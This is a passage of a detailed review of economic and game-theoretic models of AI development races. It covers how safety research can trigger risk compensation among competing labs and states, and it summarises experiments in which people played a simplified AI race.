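The leader's behaviour changes between the first two rows, even though the risk of its own partial attempt stays at 5%. At 22%, it expects both sides to be fairly careful if the follower catches up, so it is willing to wait. At 18%, it expects both to implement fully if the follower catches up, so it tries to win before then. A safety improvement can therefore make a leader hurry by changing what it expects its rival to do later.

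The figures come from a draft that its authors call preliminary, and Fudenberg and Koh cite a version dated January 2026. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published a summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed* that also includes the general result. According to the summary, risk compensation weakens or reverses safety gains when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies.

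#### Why safety gains help more when enmity is high

States with high enmity are already willing to take large risks, so making the technology safer changes their behaviour less. If enmity in the example is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the same calculation puts the switches at about 30% and 34%. Suppose research lowers the risk of a full attempt from 25% to 15%. With an enmity of 0.6, both states implement fully before and after the change, so the chance of disaster falls from 27% to 16%. With an enmity of 0.3, both held back before but now implement fully, so the chance of disaster rises from 4% to 16%.

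Higher enmity never makes the race safer, but it does make a given safety improvement more likely to help, because the states have less restraint to give up. Stafford and colleagues found that when enmity is low, a safety improvement has to be larger before it lowers the overall risk.

#### Why a follower may be more reckless than an equal

A follower that knows less than the leader can win soon only by using the most powerful version of its AI. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so it may take less risk even though the race is closer.

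In another of their examples, a full attempt has an 11% risk of disaster and a partial one has a 1% risk. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and the follower's best version has only a 3% chance of winning the race each time the follower uses it. The follower uses it anyway, because it considers losing almost as bad as a disaster. The race then has about a 41% chance of ending in disaster, compared with 7% if the two states are level. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a tie between developers that know each other's capabilities is the most dangerous case.

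The follower has to be capable enough for this to happen. A follower with almost no chance of winning does better to wait. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly found that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability. Helping a very weak follower may thus make it reckless, but a strong follower may become more careful if it is helped to catch up. A leader that faces a reckless follower may also take more risk, to win before the follower causes a disaster.

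Stafford and colleagues got similar results with more than two states, with disasters that harm only the state that causes them, and with a technology that never becomes completely safe. They advised researchers to consider holding back small safety improvements in weapons technologies until the improvements add up to a large one. They also suggested concentrating on making less powerful versions safer, so that states prefer those to the more dangerous ones. Both suggestions concern weapons, and if AI safety researchers delayed sharing their work in the same way, a developer already taking the greatest risks would go without a method that could make its systems safer.

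### When firms have reached their limit

A related model, the safety-performance tradeoff model, applies this reasoning to companies. Modeling Cooperation, a research group, worked with Robert Trager to turn it into an interactive tool. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces the tool with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every relevant company and government about it, yet several years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

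Each company chooses a combination of safety and performance. A breakthrough in safety research lets it build the same system more safely, or a more powerful system at the old level of risk. If better performance helps it beat its rivals, it may use the whole breakthrough to improve performance.

Safety improvements stop encouraging a company to take more risk once it reaches what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where further performance is too expensive to be worthwhile. A company at the boundary gains nothing from more risk, so safety improvements always make its systems safer. A company below the boundary may use small safety improvements to pursue more performance, and total safety starts to rise only when safety becomes cheap enough for the company to reach the boundary. Small improvements are therefore most useful when companies care little about safety and already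 build the most capable systems they can.

The one-developer formula illustrates this with a race between a careful developer and a careless one. Suppose both can usefully reach a capability of at most 3. The careless developer always builds at that limit, while the careful one accepts a risk of no more than 5%.

| Safety research (S) | Careful developer's capability | Careful developer's risk | Careless developer's capability | Careless developer's risk |
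|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 5% | 3 | 14% |
| 40 | 2.1 | 5% | 3 | 7% |
| 60 | 3 | 5% | 3 | 5% |

The careful developer turns every safety improvement into capability until it reaches the limit. This is complete risk compensation, but it also lets the developer catch up without lowering its standard. Meanwhile, the careless developer becomes safer without becoming more capable. Whether risk compensation is harmful therefore depends partly on who does it. A developer with a fixed limit on risk stays within it if its tests are accurate, while the developer in the earlier example accepts more risk when it has more to gain.

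The careful developer catches up only if the limit stays fixed. Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety improvement might also lead researchers to develop new technologies that raise the limit. Companies at the limit would then also show some risk compensation, though probably less than companies far below it.

Modeling Cooperation also considers it very unlikely in practice that a safety improvement would raise total risk. In its model, this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the winner depends on performance in one particular way. The one-developer model shares the first assumption but has no competition. In Stafford and colleagues' work, the increase comes from sudden switches between a few possible actions. These results don't show how often real companies would respond so strongly, and a partial loss of the safety benefit seems more likely.

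### An estimate for racing labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an idea of how large a partial loss might be. It models three AI companies from when AI automates machine-learning engineering until AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

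In Gan's main scenario, the companies use half their computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 75%. Both figures are assumptions rather than estimates. Gan then increased how much knowledge each month of safety research added.

| Productivity of safety research | Computing power used for capability research | Risk if that share had stayed at 50% | Actual risk |
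|---|---|---|---|
| Original level | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 61% | 63% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 78% | 51% | 59% |
| 2 times | 95% | 32% | 44% |

The companies lose between 26% and 34% of the safety gain by going faster. The share is largest when productivity rises by half. When productivity doubles, they lose a smaller share because they reach the 95% limit on capability research and cannot speed up further.

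When safety research becomes more productive, each extra month of it removes a larger share of the remaining danger, which makes waiting more attractive to a company. But less danger is left to remove, which weakens the reason to wait. In this range, the second effect is stronger at the pace the companies had chosen, so they speed up.

When safety research is very unproductive, improving it can make companies more cautious. With productivity at three quarters of the original level, companies use 95% of their computing power for capability research because they would learn too little by waiting to make it worthwhile, and the risk is 89%. Raising productivity to the original level makes them slow down, and the risk falls by 14 percentage points, to 75%. It would have fallen by only 11 points if they had used half their computing power for capability research in both cases. Immature safety research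 can therefore encourage racing, and the first improvements may reduce risk more than expected.

Doing more safety research has a similar effect to making it more productive. If every company has to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk falls from 75% to 54%, but capability research rises to take up the remaining 75% of computing power. Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six AI and chip companies agreed in September 2026 to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed. In the model, such audits can lower the risk but don't reduce what companies gain from going faster.

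Risk compensation also persists under a common speed limit. If the companies choose one pace together, they go extremely slowly and the risk is 5.8%. When safety research becomes 1.25 times as productive, they agree to go faster, but the risk still falls to 4.9%.

### Safety work that only delays failure

Safety work could also do harm without making anyone more reckless. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, describes a thought experiment about a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for help that would let her climb higher but would not stop her from falling. She will break a few bones if she gets no help, but if she gets it, she will fall from higher up and may die.

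The same reasoning applies to AI if three things are true: the system will eventually fail whatever anyone does, a failure is worse when the system is more powerful, and the safety measure postpones the first failure until the system is more powerful. The argument is much weaker if the measure might prevent failure altogether. Suppose a late failure does ten times as much harm as an early one. A measure that delays every failure it doesn't prevent is then worthwhile if it has more than a 90% chance of preventing failure. If a late failure does only twice as much harm, the chance need only be above 50%. This calculation leaves out the benefits of using the system in the meantime and what developers might learn from an early failure.

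Safety research that corrects only obvious faults is a more realistic danger. According to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a technology that is hard to make safe need not cause many accidents, because people may limit its use according to how safe it is. Accidents are also expensive for companies. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. The greater worry is therefore an AI that behaves well enough to be attractive but is still dangerous. A method that fixes only the faults customers can see would make companies more willing to release such a system.

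### Are AI developers holding back?

If AI companies already build and release the most capable systems they can, better safety research makes those systems safer without leading companies to take much more risk. This may well have been true of most AI development before 2026, when systems were not yet very dangerous and so companies had little reason to build weaker ones for safety. Gan's estimate also depends on how much room companies have to speed up. It assumes that they use half their computing power for capability research and could use up to 95%. Companies already using 95% could not have sped up in response to better safety research.

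OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September 2026, which shows that a leading company will sometimes stop for safety reasons. But the pauses lasted two weeks or less, so better safety methods could have brought the next system forward by only a few weeks. A company would show more restraint if it kept a finished system unreleased for many months, or chose not to train a much more capable one, because it could not make the system safe. In that case, a safety breakthrough could lead to a large and sudden increase in capability.

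Developers are more likely to show such restraint as AI systems offer greater benefits and greater dangers. Risk compensation may therefore matter more for future safety research than it has so far, particularly among careful developers, who have the most restraint to give up. The same research would still clearly make a careless rival safer if that rival had never held back.

Research that measures danger more accurately is less likely to backfire than research that makes powerful systems safer. If a test shows that a system is more dangerous than its developer believed, the developer has a reason to slow down. If rivals also trust the test, they may disagree less about the risk, which would make the most optimistic developer less likely to go ahead while the others wait. A developer that was too worried may speed up after an accurate test, but it would then be responding to the true level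 of risk.

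## Models in which a developer can wait for safety research to catch up

If safety research keeps advancing during a race, a developer can slow down until the research catches up. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how fast the research advances and what rivals do in the meantime.

Fudenberg and Koh built their model of a rising safety threshold to find out when profit-seeking firms would wait voluntarily. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A firm at full speed gains one unit of capability per period, while the safety threshold rises at a slower rate, g.

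The hazard rate, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet, is positive only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. A firm that pauses there therefore remains in danger until safety research catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns

profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing, and firms discount future profits at rate r.

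If both firms race, they always develop at full speed. If they follow the pacing strategy and are level, they race up to the threshold and then stay on it by developing at speed g. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them, but if they are far above it, they race. A firm that is behind always races to catch up, while the leader does whatever is most profitable, which may be to wait.

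### When pacing and racing can last

The result depends on the "effective hazard", the constant hazard rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value it actually has. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the effective hazard equals that rate.

Pacing can last only if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is how much faster profits grow when both firms race than when both pace. If the hazard is lower, a joint race is worth more than pacing. A firm that races alone faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much, because its rival is no further ahead, so no threat or promise can keep it on the threshold.

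Racing can last at every stage only if the effective hazard is at most (1 − g)α. Suppose a leader on the threshold faces a rival that will race whatever the leader does. If the leader slows to speed g, its profit grows more slowly by (1 − g)α. This reduction doesn't depend on β because the rival's speed doesn't change. Slowing down also removes the danger for as long as the leader stays ahead, so it is worthwhile if the effective hazard is higher than (1 − g)α.

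For example, suppose α is 2, β is 1, the discount rate is 3 and the hazard is 0.6 everywhere above the threshold. The table shows the value of each course of action, relative to the initial rate of profit, for firms that all start at the threshold.

| Speed of safety research (g) | Pacing needs a hazard of at least | Racing needs a hazard of at most | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can last |
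|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.357 | 0.385 | Racing only |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.400 | 0.385 | Either |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.455 | 0.385 | Pacing only |

In this example, faster safety research changes the outcome by letting careful firms grow faster, much as a lower safety tax would. It does not make racing any safer. Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing in their model more generally.

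Research that makes systems above the threshold less dangerous can make disaster more likely. If g is 0.5 and the hazard falls from 0.6 to 0.4, pacing can no longer last. Firms that could have avoided all danger now race, and if they never stop, disaster eventually follows.

### Why a leader may not slow down alone

When racing and pacing can both last, the firms may race even though both prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with g at 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower has a capability of 0.10. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research, the follower catches up after 0.2 periods.

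If the leader slows down and the follower keeps racing, the outcome is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start, because the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. If the follower instead slows down once it has caught up, the model's formula gives the leader about 0.370. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the follower is more than about 17% likely to do the same after catching up.

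A large lead can make waiting less attractive. The leader gains most from pacing once its rival has caught up and is pacing too, and until then the rival's progress reduces the leader's profit. In the earlier example with g at 0.5 and a hazard of 0.6, a leader on the threshold slows down only if its rival could close the gap in less than 0.044 periods at full speed. With a hazard of 0.9, the limit is 0.29 periods. If g is 0.8, the leader slows down however large its lead. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a larger lead always allows the leader at least as much safety.

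Firms also pause only if they are already close to the threshold. With g at 0.5 and a hazard of 0.6, evenly matched firms pause only if they are less than 0.019 units of capability above it. If g is 0.8, they pause when they are up to 0.11 units above it. Firms further above the threshold would lose too much growth while waiting and would be in danger throughout the wait. A profit-maximising leader is therefore least willing to wait when safety research is furthest behind.

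### When danger rises gradually

Very fast safety research doesn't always rule out racing. Suppose the hazard is zero on the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it. With the same values of α, β and r, and with g at 0.5, racing can last if the hazard rises by no more than about 7.5 per unit of distance. This limit falls only to 4 as g approaches full speed. If the hazard rises by less than 2 per unit, pacing cannot last at any speed of safety research.

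Whether faster safety research can end a race depends on how dangerous a system is when it is slightly beyond the threshold of what researchers know how to make safe. When safety research almost keeps up with full-speed development, a firm that races gains little on one that keeps pace with the research, but it also moves past the threshold slowly. If danger rises gradually above the threshold, the gain and the danger both shrink, and racing can remain worthwhile. If danger jumps as soon as a firm crosses the threshold, only the gain shrinks, and sufficiently fast safety research ends the race.

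### A developer that never crosses the threshold

The pacing strategy works partly because a firm that breaks away can expect its rival to race after it. A developer that will never cross the threshold can't threaten to do that. With g at 0.5 and a hazard of 0.6, a firm facing such a developer earns 0.400 by pacing and 0.476 by racing, so it races.

When the hazard is below (1 − g)α, a developer gains by racing past a rival that stays careful whatever others do. In the example, that gain disappears once g reaches 0.7, so faster safety research can protect the careful rival. Firms that would respond to a breakaway can sustain pacing once g reaches 0.4.

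A careful leader can keep the most capable system safe until its rival catches up, which takes longer than the lead might suggest because the leader keeps moving. The leader moves at a fraction g of full speed while its rival moves at full speed, so a lead that the rival could cover in L months lasts L/(1 − g) months. A six-month lead lasts 12 months if g is 0.5, and 30 months if g is 0.8.

### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

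These results assume that each firm immediately sees when the other speeds up, but a firm can't see this if its rival's newest models are still internal. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider a case in which a new model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed delay L.

A firm that has promised to pace can race in secret for L periods before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead of L(1 − g), which the rival cannot make up if both race from then on. Longer detection delays make cheating more profitable. The table shows the longest delay at which pacing can last if the hazard is 0.6 and the other values stay the same.

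| Speed of safety research (g) | Longest delay, in periods |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 or more | Any |

At this hazard, a race lasts 1.7 periods on average before a disaster. Faster safety research lets firms tolerate more secrecy because they gain less from breaking away. If the research is too slow for that, outside evaluators with access to internal models could shorten the delay. Such access doesn't guarantee restraint, because it is still an equilibrium for both firms to race, whatever the delay.

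#### Seeing that a rival has stopped

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) present a companion model of firms that can't restart once they have stopped. The danger comes only from advancing the technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the hazard outweighs the gain from moving ahead of a rival that has stopped at the same level of technology.

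If the news travels slowly, both firms may race until disaster, because the firm that stopped first would fall behind while the danger continued. If it travels fast enough, every race ends, but each firm would still like the other to stop first, so they may go somewhat further than they would with immediate news.

The outcome also depends on how much firms trust each other, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. If trust is very low, firms race until disaster. Two firms that are willing to stop will almost always do so if trust is high. Either can happen at intermediate levels of trust, where learning sooner whether a rival has stopped may at first make early stopping harder, because each firm would rather wait for confirmation than stop first. If the news arrives even faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile again.

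This model also allows risk compensation. In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, and firms may continue until it reaches 0.8. The chance of disaster by that point is 78%. Halving the hazard at every level of technology lets firms go further before it reaches 0.8, which raises the chance of disaster to 83%.

#### Knowing how capable a rival is

Developers may also be unsure how capable their rivals are. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the Armstrong model by letting luck affect who wins. A "decisiveness" parameter determines how much a small lead in performance matters. A lead of 0.1 wins 73% of the time if decisiveness is 10, and 99% if it is 50.

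When two states learn that they are equally capable, they cut safety to get ahead. With a decisiveness of 10 and an enmity of 0.6, they both choose safety of 0.33, so the risk of disaster is 67%. If one state instead leads by 0.5 in capability, it chooses safety of 0.77 and its rival chooses 0.43. The leader usually wins, and the overall risk is 29%. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is safer than private information on balance, except when decisiveness is high.

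Because of luck, a small cut in safety also no longer decides a race between equally capable states, so they choose more safety when it slows them down less, unlike in the Armstrong model. With a decisiveness of 10, halving the slowdown raises their safety from 0.33 to 0.67.

A mistaken belief about a rival can make a developer rush, as the race to build the atomic bomb shows. American uncertainty about Germany's progress was one reason to put speed ahead of safety, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. But accurate information can also make a developer rush. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a leader that can wait because monitoring shows that its rival is far behind. If the same monitoring later shows that the leader is about to deploy, the follower may deploy an unsafe system first.

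### When waiting means releasing second

In models of pacing, a firm can slow down and speed up again. If a single release decides the race, a firm that waits risks losing it.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the chance that a system is safe rises with the time spent on safety research. A developer compares deploying first with letting its rival deploy. The size of the shared disaster cancels out of this comparison, but the chance that the system is safe does not. If the winner takes the whole prize, a developer deploys once the prize exceeds

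cost of deployment / chance that the system is safe.

A developer's expected payoff is positive only if the prize also covers the expected loss from disaster. The table assumes that deployment costs 10 and that each developer loses 100 in a disaster.

| Chance that the system is safe | Prize at which a developer deploys | Prize at which it breaks even | Prize at which both together break even |
|---|---|---|---|
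| 50% | 20 | 120 | 220 |
| 90% | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 11.1 | 12.1 |

Suppose the prize is 15. When the chance of safety is 50%, nobody deploys. When the chance of safety rises to 90%, a developer deploys to avoid coming second, even though it expects to lose 6.5. At 99%, it deploys and expects to gain 3.9. Partial progress in safety research can thus lead to a harmful release that nobody would have made before, while further progress makes the release worthwhile.

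A developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has another reason to deploy first. If it thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 80%, deploying first lowers the expected loss from disaster by 10. This reduction covers the whole cost of deployment, so the developer will deploy however small the prize. A rival that agreed with these estimates would deploy only for a prize above 25, compared with 12.5 if it thought both systems were 80% safe. A safety test that both developers trust could therefore hold back the less safe one. Without such evidence, a careful developer that is confident in its own system could still rush to deploy.

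#### When faster learning brings earlier release

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms whose systems become better and safer with development time. The first to release gets 70% of the market. The harm from a release falls on society, so the firms ignore it. In the paper's main example, the best release time for society is 2.64. A monopolist would release at 2.40, but when two firms compete, the first release comes at 0.38.

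In this example, harm after t periods of development is exp(−2γt), where γ is the rate at which the system improves. Qi sets γ at 1. The table shows results for higher rates.

| Rate of improvement (γ) | Time of first release | Harm if the release time had stayed at 0.38 | Actual harm | Harm from a monopolist's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.002 |
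| 10 | 0.05 | Less than 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.0001 |

Faster improvement mainly leads a firm to release earlier. The firm releases as soon as 70% of the market with an unfinished system is worth as much as 30% with a finished one, which happens at a quality of about 43%. When improvement becomes twice as fast, earlier release cancels about four fifths of the reduction in harm that would otherwise follow. Harm never falls below about 0.33, however fast improvement becomes.

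This result depends on quality and safety improving together. Research that made systems safer without making them more attractive to customers would not affect when these firms release, so its full benefit would remain. A minimum standard for release would also prevent the race from cancelling the benefit.

Qi finds that firms can agree to wait for as long as a monopolist would if their commitments are credible and each can see whether the other has kept them. Waiting makes a system safer only if someone uses the time to work on it. A compulsory waiting period can backfire if firms must stop improving the system during it, because they then submit a worse system earlier to keep their place.

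### How long three companies might wait

Gan estimates how much time companies might give up in this way, using the earlier model of three AI companies. In the model, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%. But slowing down also means spending more months with each generation of dangerous systems. Without progress in safety research, it would only lengthen that exposure, so the companies would have no reason to slow down even if they could act together.

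A company accepts another month of delay if this sufficiently reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. If the companies choose one pace together, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough, because they lose only a month's discounting. A company choosing alone requires about 8.3 points. Of the difference, 7.5 points come from the competition to win the market and 0.5 from each company ignoring the danger it creates for the others.

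| How the companies choose their pace | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, and speed helps them win | 18 months | 75% |
| Together, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Separately, but speed does not affect who wins | 55 months | 12% |
| Together, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

If one company alone slows to the pace that all three would choose together, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this reduction is 27% of what a common rule would achieve.

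The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose how strongly speed affects winning so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore isn't independent evidence that competition is this strong. If the chance of catastrophe when racing is 25% instead, a company choosing alone accepts a month of delay for a reduction of only 1.7 points, and a common pace lowers the chance to 3.8%. The companies also choose one research share for the whole period, so none can slow down later, when most of the danger arises.

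### Who pays for safety research

Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. Gan fixes the share of computing power that each company devotes to safety research, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has both developers learn at the same rate. In reality, AI companies do much of the safety research themselves.

A firm may do too little safety research if the research helps everyone. Suppose two firms are pacing in the earlier example, and one can raise g from 0.5 to 0.6 by permanently giving up part of its profit. The higher g raises the value of pacing from 0.400 to 0.417 for both firms. The firm would give up at most 4% of its profit for this, even though its rival gains equally.

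If the firm could keep the method to itself and both firms advanced only as fast as they safely could, the firm would advance at 0.6 and its rival at 0.5. The firm would then give up as much as 8% of its profit for the research. Secrecy doubles the incentive to do the research, but the rival falls further behind and has more reason to abandon its own restraint.

A pause also works only if safety research continues during it. Some problems may appear only in more capable systems, and researchers can't study those problems during a pause. If g in the example fell from 0.5 to 0.2 when firms slowed down, pacing would no longer be worthwhile. If racing made safety research faster or slower, the threshold would depend on the race, and these cutoffs would no longer apply as they stand.

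### When one firm cares less about disaster

The firms in the pacing model lose only their own profits in a disaster, and they agree about the risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. But it isn't enough for only one firm to count that harm.

Suppose the speed of safety research, g, is 0.5. Pacing then needs an effective hazard of at least 0.5, but the less worried firm believes the hazard is only 0.45, so it will race. If g rises to 0.6, pacing needs a hazard of only 0.4, and the less worried firm can accept pacing too, provided it expects the careful firm to race in response if it stops pacing. If the careful firm would never do that, the less worried firm will pace only once g reaches about 0.78. Neither condition depends on how much the careful firm fears disaster.

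## Experiments with people and language models playing AI races

Most of the models so far assume that developers work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. Experimenters can check whether people behave this way by paying them to play a simplified race. Two papers from 2026 describe such races, one between people and one between language models. Both use a game that began as an evolutionary model, in which developers copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating their best choice.

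### The evolutionary game

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a race that lasts many rounds. Safe development costs c per round and advances at speed 1. Unsafe development costs nothing and advances at a higher speed, s. In each round, two developers share a benefit b from their products in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a prize, B. A developer that always chooses unsafe development has a chance p of a setback that destroys everything it has earned. A developer that chooses it half the time has half that chance.

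A population of 100 simulated developers plays this race in pairs. Some always develop safely, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Developers tend to switch to strategies that earn more, and the model shows which strategies become common in the long run.

If the prize is large and near, the cost of safety and the earnings from each round hardly matter. Two unsafe developers share the prize s times as fast as two safe ones, but keep it only with probability 1 − p, so both earn more if both are safe when p is above 1 − 1/s. Safe development spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one wins the whole prize. When p is between these two limits, everyone would earn more if all were safe, but unsafe development takes over.

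| Speed of unsafe development | Being safe is better for both if p is above | Safe development spreads if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 89% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 78% |
| 1.1 | 9% | 70% |
| 1.01 | 1% | 67% |

More mature safety research would bring s closer to 1. By these formulas, that does little to spread safe development as long as unsafe developers are even slightly faster, because the faster developer still wins everything. If the speeds become equal, a safe developer ties with an unsafe one, and safe development spreads at almost any level of risk. Similarly, in the Armstrong model, the smallest cut in safety decides the race when developers know they are tied.

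In this game, research that makes unsafe development less dangerous can also make it more common. When s is 1.5, lowering p from 80% to 70% turns a mostly safe population into a mostly unsafe one.

If the prize is very distant, the earnings from each round and the cost of safety matter more than the prize. When nobody detects unsafe development, the strategy of starting safely and then copying the rival spreads if p is above c/b. Han and colleagues set c at 1 and b at 4, which puts this threshold at 25%. Halving the cost of safety would lower it to 12.5%. Two unsafe developers still earn more than two safe ones until p reaches 50%, so Han and colleagues conclude that regulators may sometimes need to encourage risk-taking when the prize is far away. They measure social welfare by the developers' average earnings, which leaves out harm to anyone else. The 25% threshold also assumes that a developer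 faces no setback when it copies a rival's unsafe development. Otherwise, the threshold would be 50%.

When the prize is near, unsafe development is more common with more competitors, because a larger group is more likely to include a developer that never takes precautions and therefore wins.

In this model, every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed developers in networks instead. A regular grid, in which each developer has four competitors, barely changed the results. When a few developers had far more connections than the rest, unsafe development became much less common, whether the prize was near or far. Regulators might therefore influence a whole industry through a well-connected minority. But these developers differ only in their connections,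 and none has a head start. The result also applies less to a handful of leading AI companies that all compete with one another.

### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the model into a game for pairs of people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant ran a company and, after every round, saw the rival's move, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

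A Safe move advanced the company 1 step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. If both companies played Safe, each earned 1 unit that round. If both played Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe company earned 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average was nine rounds. The company with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

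Unsafe moves also created a risk that the winner would lose everything it had earned in the race. This risk was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a cap of 60%, a winner that played Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything. Tied companies faced the same kind of risk, but a company that lost the race faced none and kept its earnings from each round.

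The table shows what companies could expect to earn if they made the same move in every round.

| Risk cap | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against a Safe rival | Always Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

With the two higher caps, a company facing a rival that always played Safe would earn more by playing Safe than by always playing Unsafe. But it could earn much more by playing Unsafe just once. In a nine-round race with a cap of 60%, it would win by half a step with a 6.7% risk, and could expect to earn about 103 units instead of 59.

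#### The level of danger

After the first round, participants played Unsafe 64% of the time with a cap of 10%, and 56% of the time with a cap of 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference between the two higher caps in a comparison they had planned in advance.

The 10% treatment was added later, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. The lower cap had no statistically significant effect once the analysis allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

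Even if the difference is real, it amounts to very little risk compensation. A winner that played Unsafe as often as the average participant would have had a 33% chance of a setback with the 60% cap and 6.4% with the 10% cap. If people had been as careful with the lower cap as with the higher one, the chance with the lower cap would have been 5.6%. More reckless play cancelled only about 3% of the safety gain.

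The evolutionary model predicts a much stronger response. When developers reliably copy the more successful strategies, almost all play is Unsafe if the cap is 60%, and almost none is if the cap is 90%. Reducing the cap from 90% to 60% would therefore raise a winner's risk from almost nothing to nearly 60%. With the participants' actual behaviour, the same reduction lowered a winner's risk from 51% to 33%. Fernández Domingos and Han could fit the model to the data only by assuming that imitation was close to random.

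#### The rival's last move

Participants were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the simplest analysis that includes past moves, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of playing Unsafe by about 2.4. A participant with a 50% chance of playing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have had a 70% chance after an Unsafe one.

Part of this association may arise because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout the race. Allowing for each pair's general tendency to play Unsafe cut the comparable estimate by more than half, and chance could plausibly explain what remained. The association is therefore consistent with unsafe behaviour spreading from one company to the other, but does not establish it.

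#### Being behind

The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. As the table shows, the effect of a company's position depended on its own previous move. The table's figures are sums of coefficients from the most detailed analysis.

| Own last move | Rival's last move | Change in the odds of playing Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|---|
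| Safe | Safe | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −7% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

Participants who had just played Safe chose Unsafe more often when they were behind, while those who had just played Unsafe chose it more often when they were ahead. The result for those who had just played Safe is narrowly significant by the usual statistical test, but not if the analysis leaves out how each participant played in the first round. An analysis that assumed being ahead or behind had the same effect on everyone found slightly more Unsafe play among participants who were ahead, though this could easily be due to chance.

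Unsafe moves put a company ahead, so reckless participants were more likely to be leading. Fernández Domingos and Han did not assign positions at random, and they warn that their results don't show what caused participants' choices. They also looked for effects of position and the rival's moves only after they had found nothing in their planned comparisons.

Companies that were far behind had another reason to play Unsafe, because each Unsafe move earned 1.4 units more than a Safe one and a company certain to lose faced no risk. The reckless follower in Stafford and colleagues' model has a different motive, since it gambles on winning and suffers from any disaster it causes.

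#### Attitudes to risk

Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Participants who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe. This suggests that choosing cautious people to run AI companies might not make a race much safer. But a choice between small gambles may be a poor predictor of how someone would treat a danger to millions of people, and nobody in this experiment could harm a bystander.

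### How language models played

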